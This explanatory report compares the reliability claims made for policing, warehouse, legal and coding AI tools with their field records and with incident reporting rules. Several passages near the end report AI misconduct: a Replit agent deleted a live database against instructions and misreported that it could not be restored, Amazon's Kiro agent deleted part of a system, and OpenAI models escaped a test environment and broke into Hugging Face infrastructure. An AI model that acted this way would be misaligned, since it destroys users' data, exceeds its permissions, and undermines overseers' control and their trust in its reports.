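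Testers could measure missed shots by safely firing guns, mixed with fireworks, at random times and places in the coverage area without warning SoundThinking's reviewers. A legal analysis, *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), argues that the company has largely skipped validation tests and error-rate analysis. SoundThinking disputes this in its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), which also defends the Edgeworth audit.

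Newer work has mostly examined other questions. Type Investigations (2024) and a Chicago newspaper found that ShotSpotter had routinely missed shootings inside its Chicago coverage area. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) covers the system's first 18 months in the North Carolina city. This independent evaluation used 911 calls, public data and a tracking workbook from the vendor, ShotSpotter.

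Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in 2024. *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call* (McDevitt, 2026) reports a University of Chicago analysis which found that crime and police response times did not increase afterwards. This finding helps assess whether the system was worth its price, but not whether it was accurate, since an accurate system might not reduce crime. The city may now buy gunshot detection again. SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology* reports that the council voted 43 to 7 on November 18, 2026 to have a contract finalised within 30 days.

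### Flock's 96 percent and Roseville's 71 percent

Flock Safety is the leading US supplier of automated plate readers, with about 7,000 police customers. Its roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software reads the plates and compares them with a hotlist of stolen or wanted vehicles. Flock reports accuracy above 96 percent under optimal conditions, but in Roseville, California, 71 percent of alerts were wrong.

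The second figure comes from the Roseville Police Department, which analysed 1,427 alerts for stolen vehicles and felonies. The cameras misread the plate in 1,011 cases and matched it correctly in 416. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by the public relations firm Red Banyan, dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024.

Several figures are in circulation, and each is a share of something different:

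| Figure | Source | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Over 98% | Flock | Passing vehicles whose plate the camera records |
| Over 96% | Flock | Characters read correctly, according to Red Banyan |
| 93% | Flock, in litigation | Plates captured accurately |
| 71% | Roseville police | Stolen-vehicle and felony alerts with a misread plate |

Flock's 96 percent and Roseville's 71 percent can both be true because they measure different things, though Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* treats the difference as the gap between laboratory and street performance. Wanted cars are rare, so the few misreadings that match a wanted plate can outnumber the correct alerts. An outsider would need to know how many plates Roseville's cameras read, and how many of those readings were wrong, to calculate the error rate per plate. If the cameras read 10 million plates, for example, the 1,011 false alerts would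 be about one for every 10,000 readings.

Roseville's result still matters because officers respond to alerts, not to individual characters. It may not apply elsewhere. Flock says the city uses older cameras that photograph only the rear of each car and are mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends. The cameras also made some errors repeatedly, misreading one resident's plate at least six times. The problem continued after the period analyzed, and in April 2025 a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong.

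Flock's accuracy figures, 96 percent for characters and 93 percent for whole plates, are hard to reconcile. If the software gets 4 percent of characters wrong, a seven-character plate contains 0.28 errors on average. Red Banyan assumes that the errors are independent, in which case only about 75 percent of plates would be completely correct. For 93 percent to be correct, each misread plate would need four wrong characters on average. That could happen if most errors came from plates covered in mud, but the examples from Roseville involve one misread digit, such as a 9 read as an 8. The 96 percent may actually refer to whole plates, or the two figures may come from different conditions. Flock has not published its method, so outsiders cannot tell.

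Flock also says that only nine in every million vehicle alerts are flagged as inaccurate, a figure that Security Management's *Clocking Flock* could not verify. If Roseville had flagged all its misreadings, Flock would have needed 112 million alerts to keep the rate that low, even with no errors anywhere else. The claim probably has the same weakness as ShotSpotter's, since an error counts only if someone flags it.

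None of Roseville's misreadings led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the hotlist entry and asks the agency that listed the vehicle whether it is still wanted. Officers must then read the actual plate and confirm it by radio before they stop anyone. Forrester blames the city for failing to enforce this policy and cites a dispatch supervisor who had memorised one frequently misread plate. The supervisor's familiarity with the plate better supports the opposite conclusion, that staff had learned to recognise and reject the error.

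### When the camera is right and the list is wrong

A perfect plate reader would still cause wrongful stops if a hotlist contained cars police had already recovered. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department’s ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined two months of alerts from cameras inside police cars, made by Axon rather than Flock. In 161 cases the camera read the plate correctly, but the vehicle was not stolen. In 337 cases officers recovered a stolen vehicle.

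The records do not support Red Banyan's conclusion, reached by adding these two numbers, that about one in three alerts was false. The alerts involved 5,911 different plates, and for 4,575 of them officers had chosen "no action taken" or recorded nothing. The 161 cases are 2.7 percent of the plates, but that is a minimum, because nobody knows how many of the remaining vehicles were stolen. The inspector general warned that the data were neither complete nor accurate.

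Such errors can be dangerous. Of the 68 Los Angeles stops that led to arrests, 46 involved high-risk tactics, in which officers draw their weapons and order people out of the car. In Oak Park, police typically released the driver because of a data problem in at least a third of the stops that followed a Flock alert.

The Institute for Justice, which represents residents suing two cities over plate readers, found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which police stopped, detained or arrested innocent people after an error involving a fixed camera. Officers pointed guns in nearly two-thirds of them. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera misread a 7 as a 2, and police set a dog on the driver and jailed him for several hours. Machine errors account for about a third of the cases, and in most of the others, officers had entered the wrong details or misunderstood the data.

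The institute collected these cases from press reports and court records, so the true number is probably higher. It also argues that, because Flock's cameras make about 20 billion readings a month, 93 percent accuracy implies more than a billion wrong ones. The arithmetic is correct, but most wrong readings match nothing on a hotlist and have no consequences for the driver. Police departments do not publish the number of wrongful stops per thousand alerts, which would be the useful figure.

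### Weapon scanners

Evolv Technology sells walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners could detect all weapons without flagging harmless personal items. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab another student. After the school changed the settings to catch more knives, half the alarms were false.

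Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about its scanners' accuracy and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said that the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not its technology. But the scanner's performance at the school contradicts that marketing, because it missed a large knife at one setting and stopped people for harmless objects at another.

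New York's police tested Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. They reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms (4.3 percent of scans), 12 knives and no guns. If the knives were the only correct alerts, about 9 percent of alerts were correct. The city did not say how many of the knives were illegal. Evolv's chief executive had already told investors that subways were not a good place for the product.

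The pilot could not measure the share of weapons the scanners detected because police did not search everyone who passed without an alarm. Finding no guns may mean that nobody carried one or that the scanners missed them. To establish the detection rate, testers would have to carry hidden weapons through the scanners at the setting police use with the public, and publish the misses alongside the false alarms.

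### The false alarm in Baltimore County

Other products scan ordinary camera footage for guns. On October 20, 2025, software from the company Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding a crisp packet. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him before they found he was unarmed.

The school district's security staff had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended, because the system passes possible threats to people for a quick decision.

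That defence separates the software from the way the school used it, but the vendor sold both a detector and a promise of human review. The human reviewers reached the right answer, but their message did not get through in time. In Roseville, by contrast, officers could not act until someone had confirmed the plate. To show how often the software is wrong, the district would have to publish how many alerts it received and how many involved real guns.

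### Facial recognition: good tests and poor photographs

Facial recognition software scores very well in official tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly measures how often programs find the right person in a large collection of photographs. In 2018 the best programs failed in about 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014. The Japanese company NEC announced in 2025 that its program had an error rate of 0.07 percent when searching among 12 million people.

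These results come mainly from clear, front-facing pictures such as police mugshots, and they measure searches for people who are in the database. A detective may have only a blurred still from a shop camera, taken from above, and the thief may not be in the database. Many police systems return a list of the most similar faces even when the right person is missing, so the search can produce a convincing lookalike.

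Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a watch theft he had not committed. A face recognition search using a poor image from the shop's camera had returned his old driving licence photograph. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft in person. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

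The line-up was not independent of the facial recognition match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone who knew the thief only from that video was likely to pick him too. In 2023 Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition match and a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the suspect as pregnant.

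In January 2025 the Washington Post counted eight known wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. Police could have ruled out most of the eight through basic checks, such as checking alibis or tattoos. The count is a minimum, because police do not always tell defendants that they used the software. Nobody can calculate a rate from the count, because there is no record of how many searches led to arrests. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

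### Live scanning in London

London's Metropolitan Police scans crowds with NEC software and compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people. The force publishes how many faces it scans and how many alerts are false, which makes its record much easier to assess than those of most US forces. In the year to September 2025 it scanned about 3.1 million faces and received roughly 2,000 alerts, of which 10 were false.

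The risk of a false alert to a passer-by was low, at 0.0003 percent of faces scanned, or one in about 310,000. About 0.5 percent of alerts, or one in 200, were false, which is also low and is the more useful figure for an officer deciding how far to trust an alert. Both rates are more credible than ShotSpotter's false alert rate because an officer who stops someone can usually establish who that person is within minutes.

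The published figures do not show how many wanted people walked past without an alert. The National Physical Laboratory, a British government measurement institute, tested for such misses in 2023 by sending volunteers past the cameras. At the setting the laboratory examined most closely, the system recognised 89 percent of the volunteers on its watchlist.

Eight of the 10 false alerts in London involved Black people. With so few cases, whether this suggests bias depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black, software that treated everyone equally would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing eight or more such errors out of the 10. If 30 percent were Black, the chance would be 0.2 percent. The watchlist also matters, because a passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it if it contains many people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

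Larger tests give firmer evidence that some face recognition programs make more errors with some racial groups. In 2019, NIST found that many programs comparing pairs of photographs wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The most accurate programs had much smaller differences. In the 2023 British test, the live system showed no significant racial difference at the recommended threshold, but it made more false matches for Black people when the threshold was lower.

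A test published in December 2025 found a much wider gap in different software, which British police use to search stored photographs. At one threshold setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. These percentages do not apply to London's live cameras. Police forces should publish the threshold they use along with their accuracy figures, because changing it can make a system that treats groups similarly much less fair.

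## What does the record show for AI in warehouses, factories and office work?

Amazon says that robots make its warehouses safer. The best available study partly supports this claim. Warehouses with robots had fewer injuries that kept people off work, but many more that did not. US employers have to log such injuries, though the logs don't show whether AI played a part. Office software has no comparable log, so the evidence comes from researchers' tests, court papers and a few companies' own files.

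### What Amazon says about its robots

Amazon began bringing robots into its warehouses in 2014, and its executives have repeatedly said the robots improve safety, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, an article republished by a coalition of US labour unions. Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023) reports that the company said in 2023 that its new robotic system, Sequoia, would reduce injuries through better-designed workstations.

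In its review of 2025, Amazon says robotic arms now help sort and lift packages and a mobile robot moves heavy carts, so people do less lifting and pushing. It also reports that recordable injuries, which need more than basic first aid, fell by 39 percent per worker in its US warehouses over six years, and that injuries that kept people off work fell by 79 percent.

These trends can't show what the robots contributed, because Amazon also changed its training, equipment and building layouts. A better test is to compare warehouses with and without robots.

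### Fewer severe injuries, more of the others

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses, with and without robots, between 2016 and 2020. In warehouses with robots, severe injuries, defined as those that caused the worker to miss work, were 40 percent lower, while non-severe injuries were 77 percent higher. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, which often lead to lighter duties.

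The union coalition counts an injury as serious if it leads to missed work or light duty, which includes many injuries that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. This may be why the coalition's figures seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. By the coalition's definition, Amazon's robotic warehouses had 7.3 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2021, compared with 5.7 at its other warehouses, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Shows Injury Rate at Amazon Warehouses is Up From 2020* (2022).

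A rough calculation shows that the two results are consistent. In 2020 Amazon's US sites had 2.6 lost-time injuries and 3.3 light-duty injuries per 100 full-time workers, or 5.9 in total. Reducing the lost-time rate by 40 percent and raising the light-duty rate by 77 percent gives a total of 7.4. That is an increase of 25 percent, close to the unions' 28 percent gap for 2021. The calculation is rough because the 2020 rates already include warehouses with robots.

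Amazon's claim therefore holds only for injuries that keep people off work, not for injuries overall. Robotic warehouses may have been quicker to offer injured people light duty, which would make some severe injuries count as non-severe without making anyone safer. That can't explain the whole pattern, since in the calculation above light-duty injuries rise by 2.5 per 100 workers while lost-time injuries fall by only 1.0.

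The study is a working paper that reports only an association, and Amazon may have put robots in warehouses that already differed from the rest. The data also end before Amazon introduced Sequoia.

### Injuries from the pace of work

A robot can contribute to an injury without touching anyone. In a robotic warehouse, machines bring the shelves to a worker, who stands in one place and repeats the same few movements. In online posts, workers at these sites described the job as "not physically exhausting", but some reported targets two to three times those at older sites. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace.

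*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP), cites workers at robotic sites who said Amazon expected them to pick as many as 450 items an hour, or one every eight seconds, and to put away as many as 350. These are the highest figures workers mentioned. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes how software enforces the pace by comparing each worker's output with a target, often through a handheld device.

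Amazon told the committee that it has no fixed quotas, and says in its published reply that it bases its expectations on what most workers at a site already achieve. A target set this way can still be fast enough to injure workers' backs and shoulders.

The most direct evidence on pace comes from Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study begun in 2020. It examined two temporary pandemic policies: more time off and a pause in disciplining workers who missed speed requirements. The study found that both lowered the risk of injury and recommended making them permanent, but Amazon's leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*.

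Amazon replies that its own economists found the study flawed. It also cites a Washington state case in which a judge, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling survived an appeal. The ruling weakens the case against Amazon, but it does not show that the pace is safe. Outsiders could judge Soteria if Amazon published its data and the economists' critique.

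Amazon's other main argument is less persuasive. Amazon says that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as deliveries became faster, but they fell. Yet it attributes the faster deliveries to moving products closer to customers, not to people working harder. If so, the fall in injuries is not evidence that working harder is safe.

Injuries also rise during sales. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) counts 1,032 serious injuries at Amazon in the week of its Prime Day sale in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. More people work longer hours in such weeks, so the higher count doesn't prove that each hour was more dangerous. The Center, a union coalition, says internal records obtained by the Senate committee show higher injury rates in peak weeks.

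### Is Amazon safer than other employers?

Amazon has to file its injury logs with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. From these logs, the Strategic Organizing Center calculated the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers at Amazon's US warehouse and delivery sites:

| Year | Missed work | Light duty | Other | All recorded injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
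| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

Amazon emphasises lost-time injuries in its reports, and these more than halved. But light-duty injuries rose by over a third, so the total fell by only about 10 percent. In 2024, light-duty cases led to an average of 58 days of restricted work each. Amazon has called the reporting categories "subjective" and said that competitors use different codes, according to The Nation (2024). That is a reason to compare totals, which don't depend on whether an injured person goes home or gets an easier job.

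In 2024 Amazon's warehouses had 6.2 recorded injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.7 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon reports a further fall of 16 percent in 2025, which would bring its rate to about 5.2, still roughly 40 percent above the others' 2024 rate. In 2021 the company promised to halve its overall injury rate by 2025, to 3.3. Even if the rate at all its US sites had fallen by 19 percent, as Amazon reports for its courier operations, the overall rate would be about 4.9.

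The starting year also makes Amazon's improvement look larger. Its six-year comparison shows a 39 percent improvement from 2019, when its warehouse injury rate was 24 percent higher than in 2017, according to the Senate HELP Committee. Measured from 2017, the improvement is just under a quarter.

Amazon prefers to compare its warehouses with others that have at least 1,000 employees, because its own average 1,400. Size could affect the kind of work people do, so the choice is reasonable in principle. But Amazon employed nearly 80 percent of the people in such warehouses in 2023, so the benchmark consisted mostly of its own workers. Even then, Amazon's rate was higher than the benchmark, at 6.5 injuries per 100 workers compared with 5.4.

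Amazon does better in courier and express delivery, where it had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, against an industry rate of 9.7. This comparison may also make Amazon look safer than it is, because it relies heavily on contractors to drive its vans and their injuries don't appear in its logs, while other courier companies' figures may include their drivers.

The logs may be incomplete. The Senate report argues that Amazon's first-aid clinics delay outside treatment, which can keep an injury below the reporting threshold. Amazon denies this and says that an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors. If the committee is right, Amazon's true rate is higher than the table shows.

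### What injury records reveal about industrial robots

Collisions with robots are easier to recognise than injuries from a faster pace of work, but they are still hard to count from official records. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state insurer's files for words such as "robot" and "auto". Three reviewers then read each of the 2,399 resulting claims and confirmed that 1,076 involved a robot.

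Contact with an object or equipment caused 58 percent of these injuries. Overexertion, for example while loading parts, caused another 21 percent, and falls, slips and trips caused 11 percent. Most injuries were minor, since 85 percent of the claimants missed no more than a week of work. Six people could never work again, and one claim involved a death.

Seventy-five percent of the claims came from manufacturing, and 87 percent involved a robot fixed in place. Only four claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities combined. That count may understate how often warehouse robots hurt people. Large employers in Ohio can insure themselves, so their claims may be missing, and a worker who strains a shoulder while keeping up with a robot may never mention the robot on the form.

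The number of robot claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and technology contributed. That is plausible because companies worldwide were installing more robots, but nobody recorded how many robots Ohio's workplaces had or how many hours people spent near them. The study therefore can't give an injury rate or show how much safer each robot became.

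Other counts have the same gap. The paper cites 41 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017 and 77 incidents reported to OSHA as severe from 2015 to 2022. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* found 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019. Manufacturing accounted for 96 percent of them, mostly because it used 89 percent of the country's industrial robots.

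None of these records reliably identifies AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles US injury figures, codes the type of injury, the body part, the event, the source of harm, the worker's activity and the location. According to the Bureau, the code for the source of harm comes from a question on OSHA's form about which object or substance "directly harmed the employee". The answer can be a robot arm but not a program that set the pace of work, and it doesn't show whether the arm was guided by AI or repeating a fixed movement. In Ohio, the claim descriptions were so short that reviewers often couldn't tell whether the robot was inside a safety cage (55 percent of claims) or switched on (33 percent).

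OSHA could fix part of this by adding questions to its form about whether an automated machine was involved and whether software assigned or timed the task. Employers would also have to report the hours people worked under each system so that analysts could calculate injury rates.

### Legal research tools that promised no hallucinations

Companies selling AI tools that answer lawyers' questions made some of the boldest claims in office software. In 2023 Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters of avoiding them, and LexisNexis of guaranteeing "hallucination-free" legal citations. The companies based these claims on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer based on them.

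*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study by a Stanford University team led by Magesh and Surani, tested these promises. The researchers fixed their method in advance and put about 200 legal questions to each product. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about one in six answers, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in about one in three. All three did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

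The Stanford results refute any claim to have eliminated hallucinations, since a few clear errors are enough to do that. LexisNexis said it guaranteed only real, linked citations, not perfect answers. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence it follows, which would mislead a lawyer who relied on that sentence. The Stanford test counted that as a hallucination, so its overall figure doesn't directly refute the LexisNexis guarantee.

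Thomson Reuters objected that its own tests, based on how customers use the product, had found about 90 percent accuracy. The choice of questions could explain much of the difference, because some of Stanford's questions contained a false premise to test whether the software would correct it. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary use that outsiders can check. But even by the company's figure, about one answer in ten was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to avoid hallucinations.

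Today's language models are far stronger than those behind the 2024 products, so the Stanford percentages no longer describe what a law firm would buy. This doesn't establish how often the current products are wrong. To find out, researchers could ask the new versions the same questions, and lawyers could check a random sample of the answers their firms receive.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings offer evidence from real use, but they mostly concern other products. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. By late 2025, a public list kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin included more than 500 cases of AI-invented material in court documents. Many of the people involved had no lawyer. Many entries don't identify the tool used, but when they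 do, it is often ChatGPT or another general chatbot.

The list therefore can't disprove the legal publishers' claims, but some cases do involve specialist tools. In Lacey v. State Farm, a California insurance dispute, lawyers said in 2025 that they had prepared an outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. About nine of the 27 citations in the resulting brief were wrong, and at least two cited decisions did not exist. The court-appointed official who discovered this ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. The public record doesn't show which of the three tools produced the false citations.

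The list may have grown partly because AI is more widely used and because judges and opposing lawyers check filings more closely. The list includes only errors that a court mentioned, and nobody knows how many filings drafted with AI contained no errors.

### Software agents: test scores and working time

Companies often cite benchmark scores when they advertise AI agents that write and run code. A common benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems from public software projects, and an agent solves a problem if its changes pass the project's tests. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 62 percent of the problems.

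That spring METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measured how such tools affected people's work. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or its predecessor. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 percent), although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

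Both results can be correct. The benchmark checks whether code passes a set of tests, while the trial also counted the time people spent writing instructions, waiting, and correcting code that was not good enough to keep. The programmers' mistaken impression is a reason to doubt customer surveys, which vendors often use as evidence of time saved.

The 2025 trial is a poor guide to today's agents. METR wrote in February 2026 that programmers were probably faster with newer tools, but it considered its new data unreliable because many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Current models are far stronger still and can finish tasks that the models in the trial could not. Their test scores still don't show how often they fail in use. Companies may give better agents longer tasks and wider access, so failures may become rarer but more damaging.

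### When an agent deletes the data

In July 2025 an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

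The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and recreated part of a system at the company's cloud business, which led to a 13-hour interruption of one service. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer had given the tool broader permissions than intended. Even if that is right, customers who give an agent the same permissions face the same risk.

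These cases prove that agents can destroy data in ordinary use, but they don't establish how often this happens, because the companies don't publish how many tasks their agents attempt with access to live systems, or the deletions that users never made public. A benchmark is unlikely to provide that rate, since a test that scores the finished code doesn't measure damage to anything outside it.

### What Microsoft's incident files contain

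Companies that run AI services keep much better records than the public sees. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, had access to Microsoft's files from June 2020 to February 2024, which contained hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI. At Microsoft, an "incident" is a fault in a service, whether or not it harmed anyone.

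People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3 percent of these incidents before any automatic monitor did, compared with 13.7 percent for Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms, 11.0 percent compared with 3.8 percent. One possible reason is that many of these monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. Another is that 45.9 percent of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed as they matured.

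The 38.3 percent is a share of the incidents that people or monitors detected, so it leaves out faults that both missed. It doesn't measure how often AI answers were wrong. Microsoft withheld the actual counts, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from the study. The study also covers only one company and ends before most businesses began to use agents.

Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, about half involved poor performance, such as slow responses, and 36 percent involved failed deployments. The other 14.5 percent involved invalid model output. Users often had to report these incidents because a monitor that tracks response times and failed requests does not detect a wrong answer that is fast and well written.

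## Which incident reporting regimes expose the gap?

US crash reporting comes closest to exposing a gap between a reliability claim and a field record. Companies must report serious crashes, and the public can read most of the reports, so if an operator also publishes its mileage, as Waymo does, outsiders can test its claim. The newer AI laws in Europe, California and New York will expose much less, because they cover only severe events, don't require reports to include how much the system was used, and don't make the reports public.

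### Eight features that decide whether a claim can be tested

An incident count is more likely to be complete when reporting is a legal duty with a clear threshold, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. Exposure data make it possible to convert the count into a rate. Near-miss reports can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, public access to the data lets outsiders repeat the calculation, and an independent investigation can establish whether the AI caused the event.

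| Feature | US car crashes | US medical devices | US policing | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes | Yes | No national duty | Yes, in practice from December 2027 | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes for accidents |
| Clear threshold | Yes | Partly | None | Partly | Yes, but very high | Yes, but very high | Yes for accidents |
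| Deadline | 5 days for serious crashes | Usually 30 days | None | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | Immediate for accidents |
| Exposure data | Not required | Not required | Rarely available | Not in the reports | Not required | Not required | Yes, flights and hours flown |
| Near misses | No | Some malfunctions | No | No | One narrow type | One narrow type | Yes, voluntary and confidential |
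| Public access | Yes, with parts withheld | Yes | Varies by city | No | No | No | Yes, with reporters' names removed |
| Independent investigation | By the regulator, in some cases | Mostly by the company | By some city auditors | By the company, with official oversight | Not required | Not required | Yes, by a separate agency |
| Penalty for silence | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for accidents |

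The incident reporting systems for cars and medical devices don't collect exposure data, so outsiders can calculate an incident rate only if the company chooses to provide that data. Waymo does, but the TruDi surgical navigation system has no public usage figures.

A vague threshold gives companies a way to avoid reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes how carmakers under investigation denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the same fault. The paper also cites research on US state data breach reporting rules, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

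Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They describe reporting systems by seven choices: the system's goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The goal affects most of the other choices. People are more willing to admit mistakes if they won't be punished, but a regulator that wants to hold companies responsible needs the power to punish them, so few systems serve both learning and accountability.

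The seven choices do not include exposure data, because the framework is about collecting and using reports rather than testing reliability claims. A government could therefore follow it closely and still be unable to calculate an incident rate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, high-risk systems include those used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into certain regulated products.

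Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
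- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The Act also sets final deadlines, counted from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident:

| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries | 2 days |
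| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause.

Reports go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. That authority must immediately notify the European Commission. A company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model usually reports to the Commission's AI Office instead. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine these reports or share them with the public. A hospital or police force considering a product may therefore never learn that regulators have received incident reports about it.

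Article 73's reporting duty has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define them. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, so in practice the reporting duty should begin on the same dates. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

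Companies also need to know how regulators will interpret the definition. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft on September 26, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The Commission still described the guidance as in preparation when it later proposed the amendment.

Once the Article 73 reporting duty applies, it could reveal some of the failures that US rules miss. If police arrest the wrong person after a false face recognition match, the arrest may breach fundamental rights and so require a report. But the provider can report the arrest only if it hears about it and connects it with its software. Article 73 also doesn't require a report when a tool's accuracy slowly declines, unless someone can trace a serious harm to the tool. For AI medical devices, it covers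 only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate EU rules cover injuries.

Article 72 could be more useful for testing accuracy claims. It requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout a product's life. Such data could show a decline that no single incident would reveal. But providers do the monitoring and need not publish the results. The duty also excludes sensitive operational data from police forces. Unless regulators request the files and publish their findings, buyers will still have only the vendor's claim.

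Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

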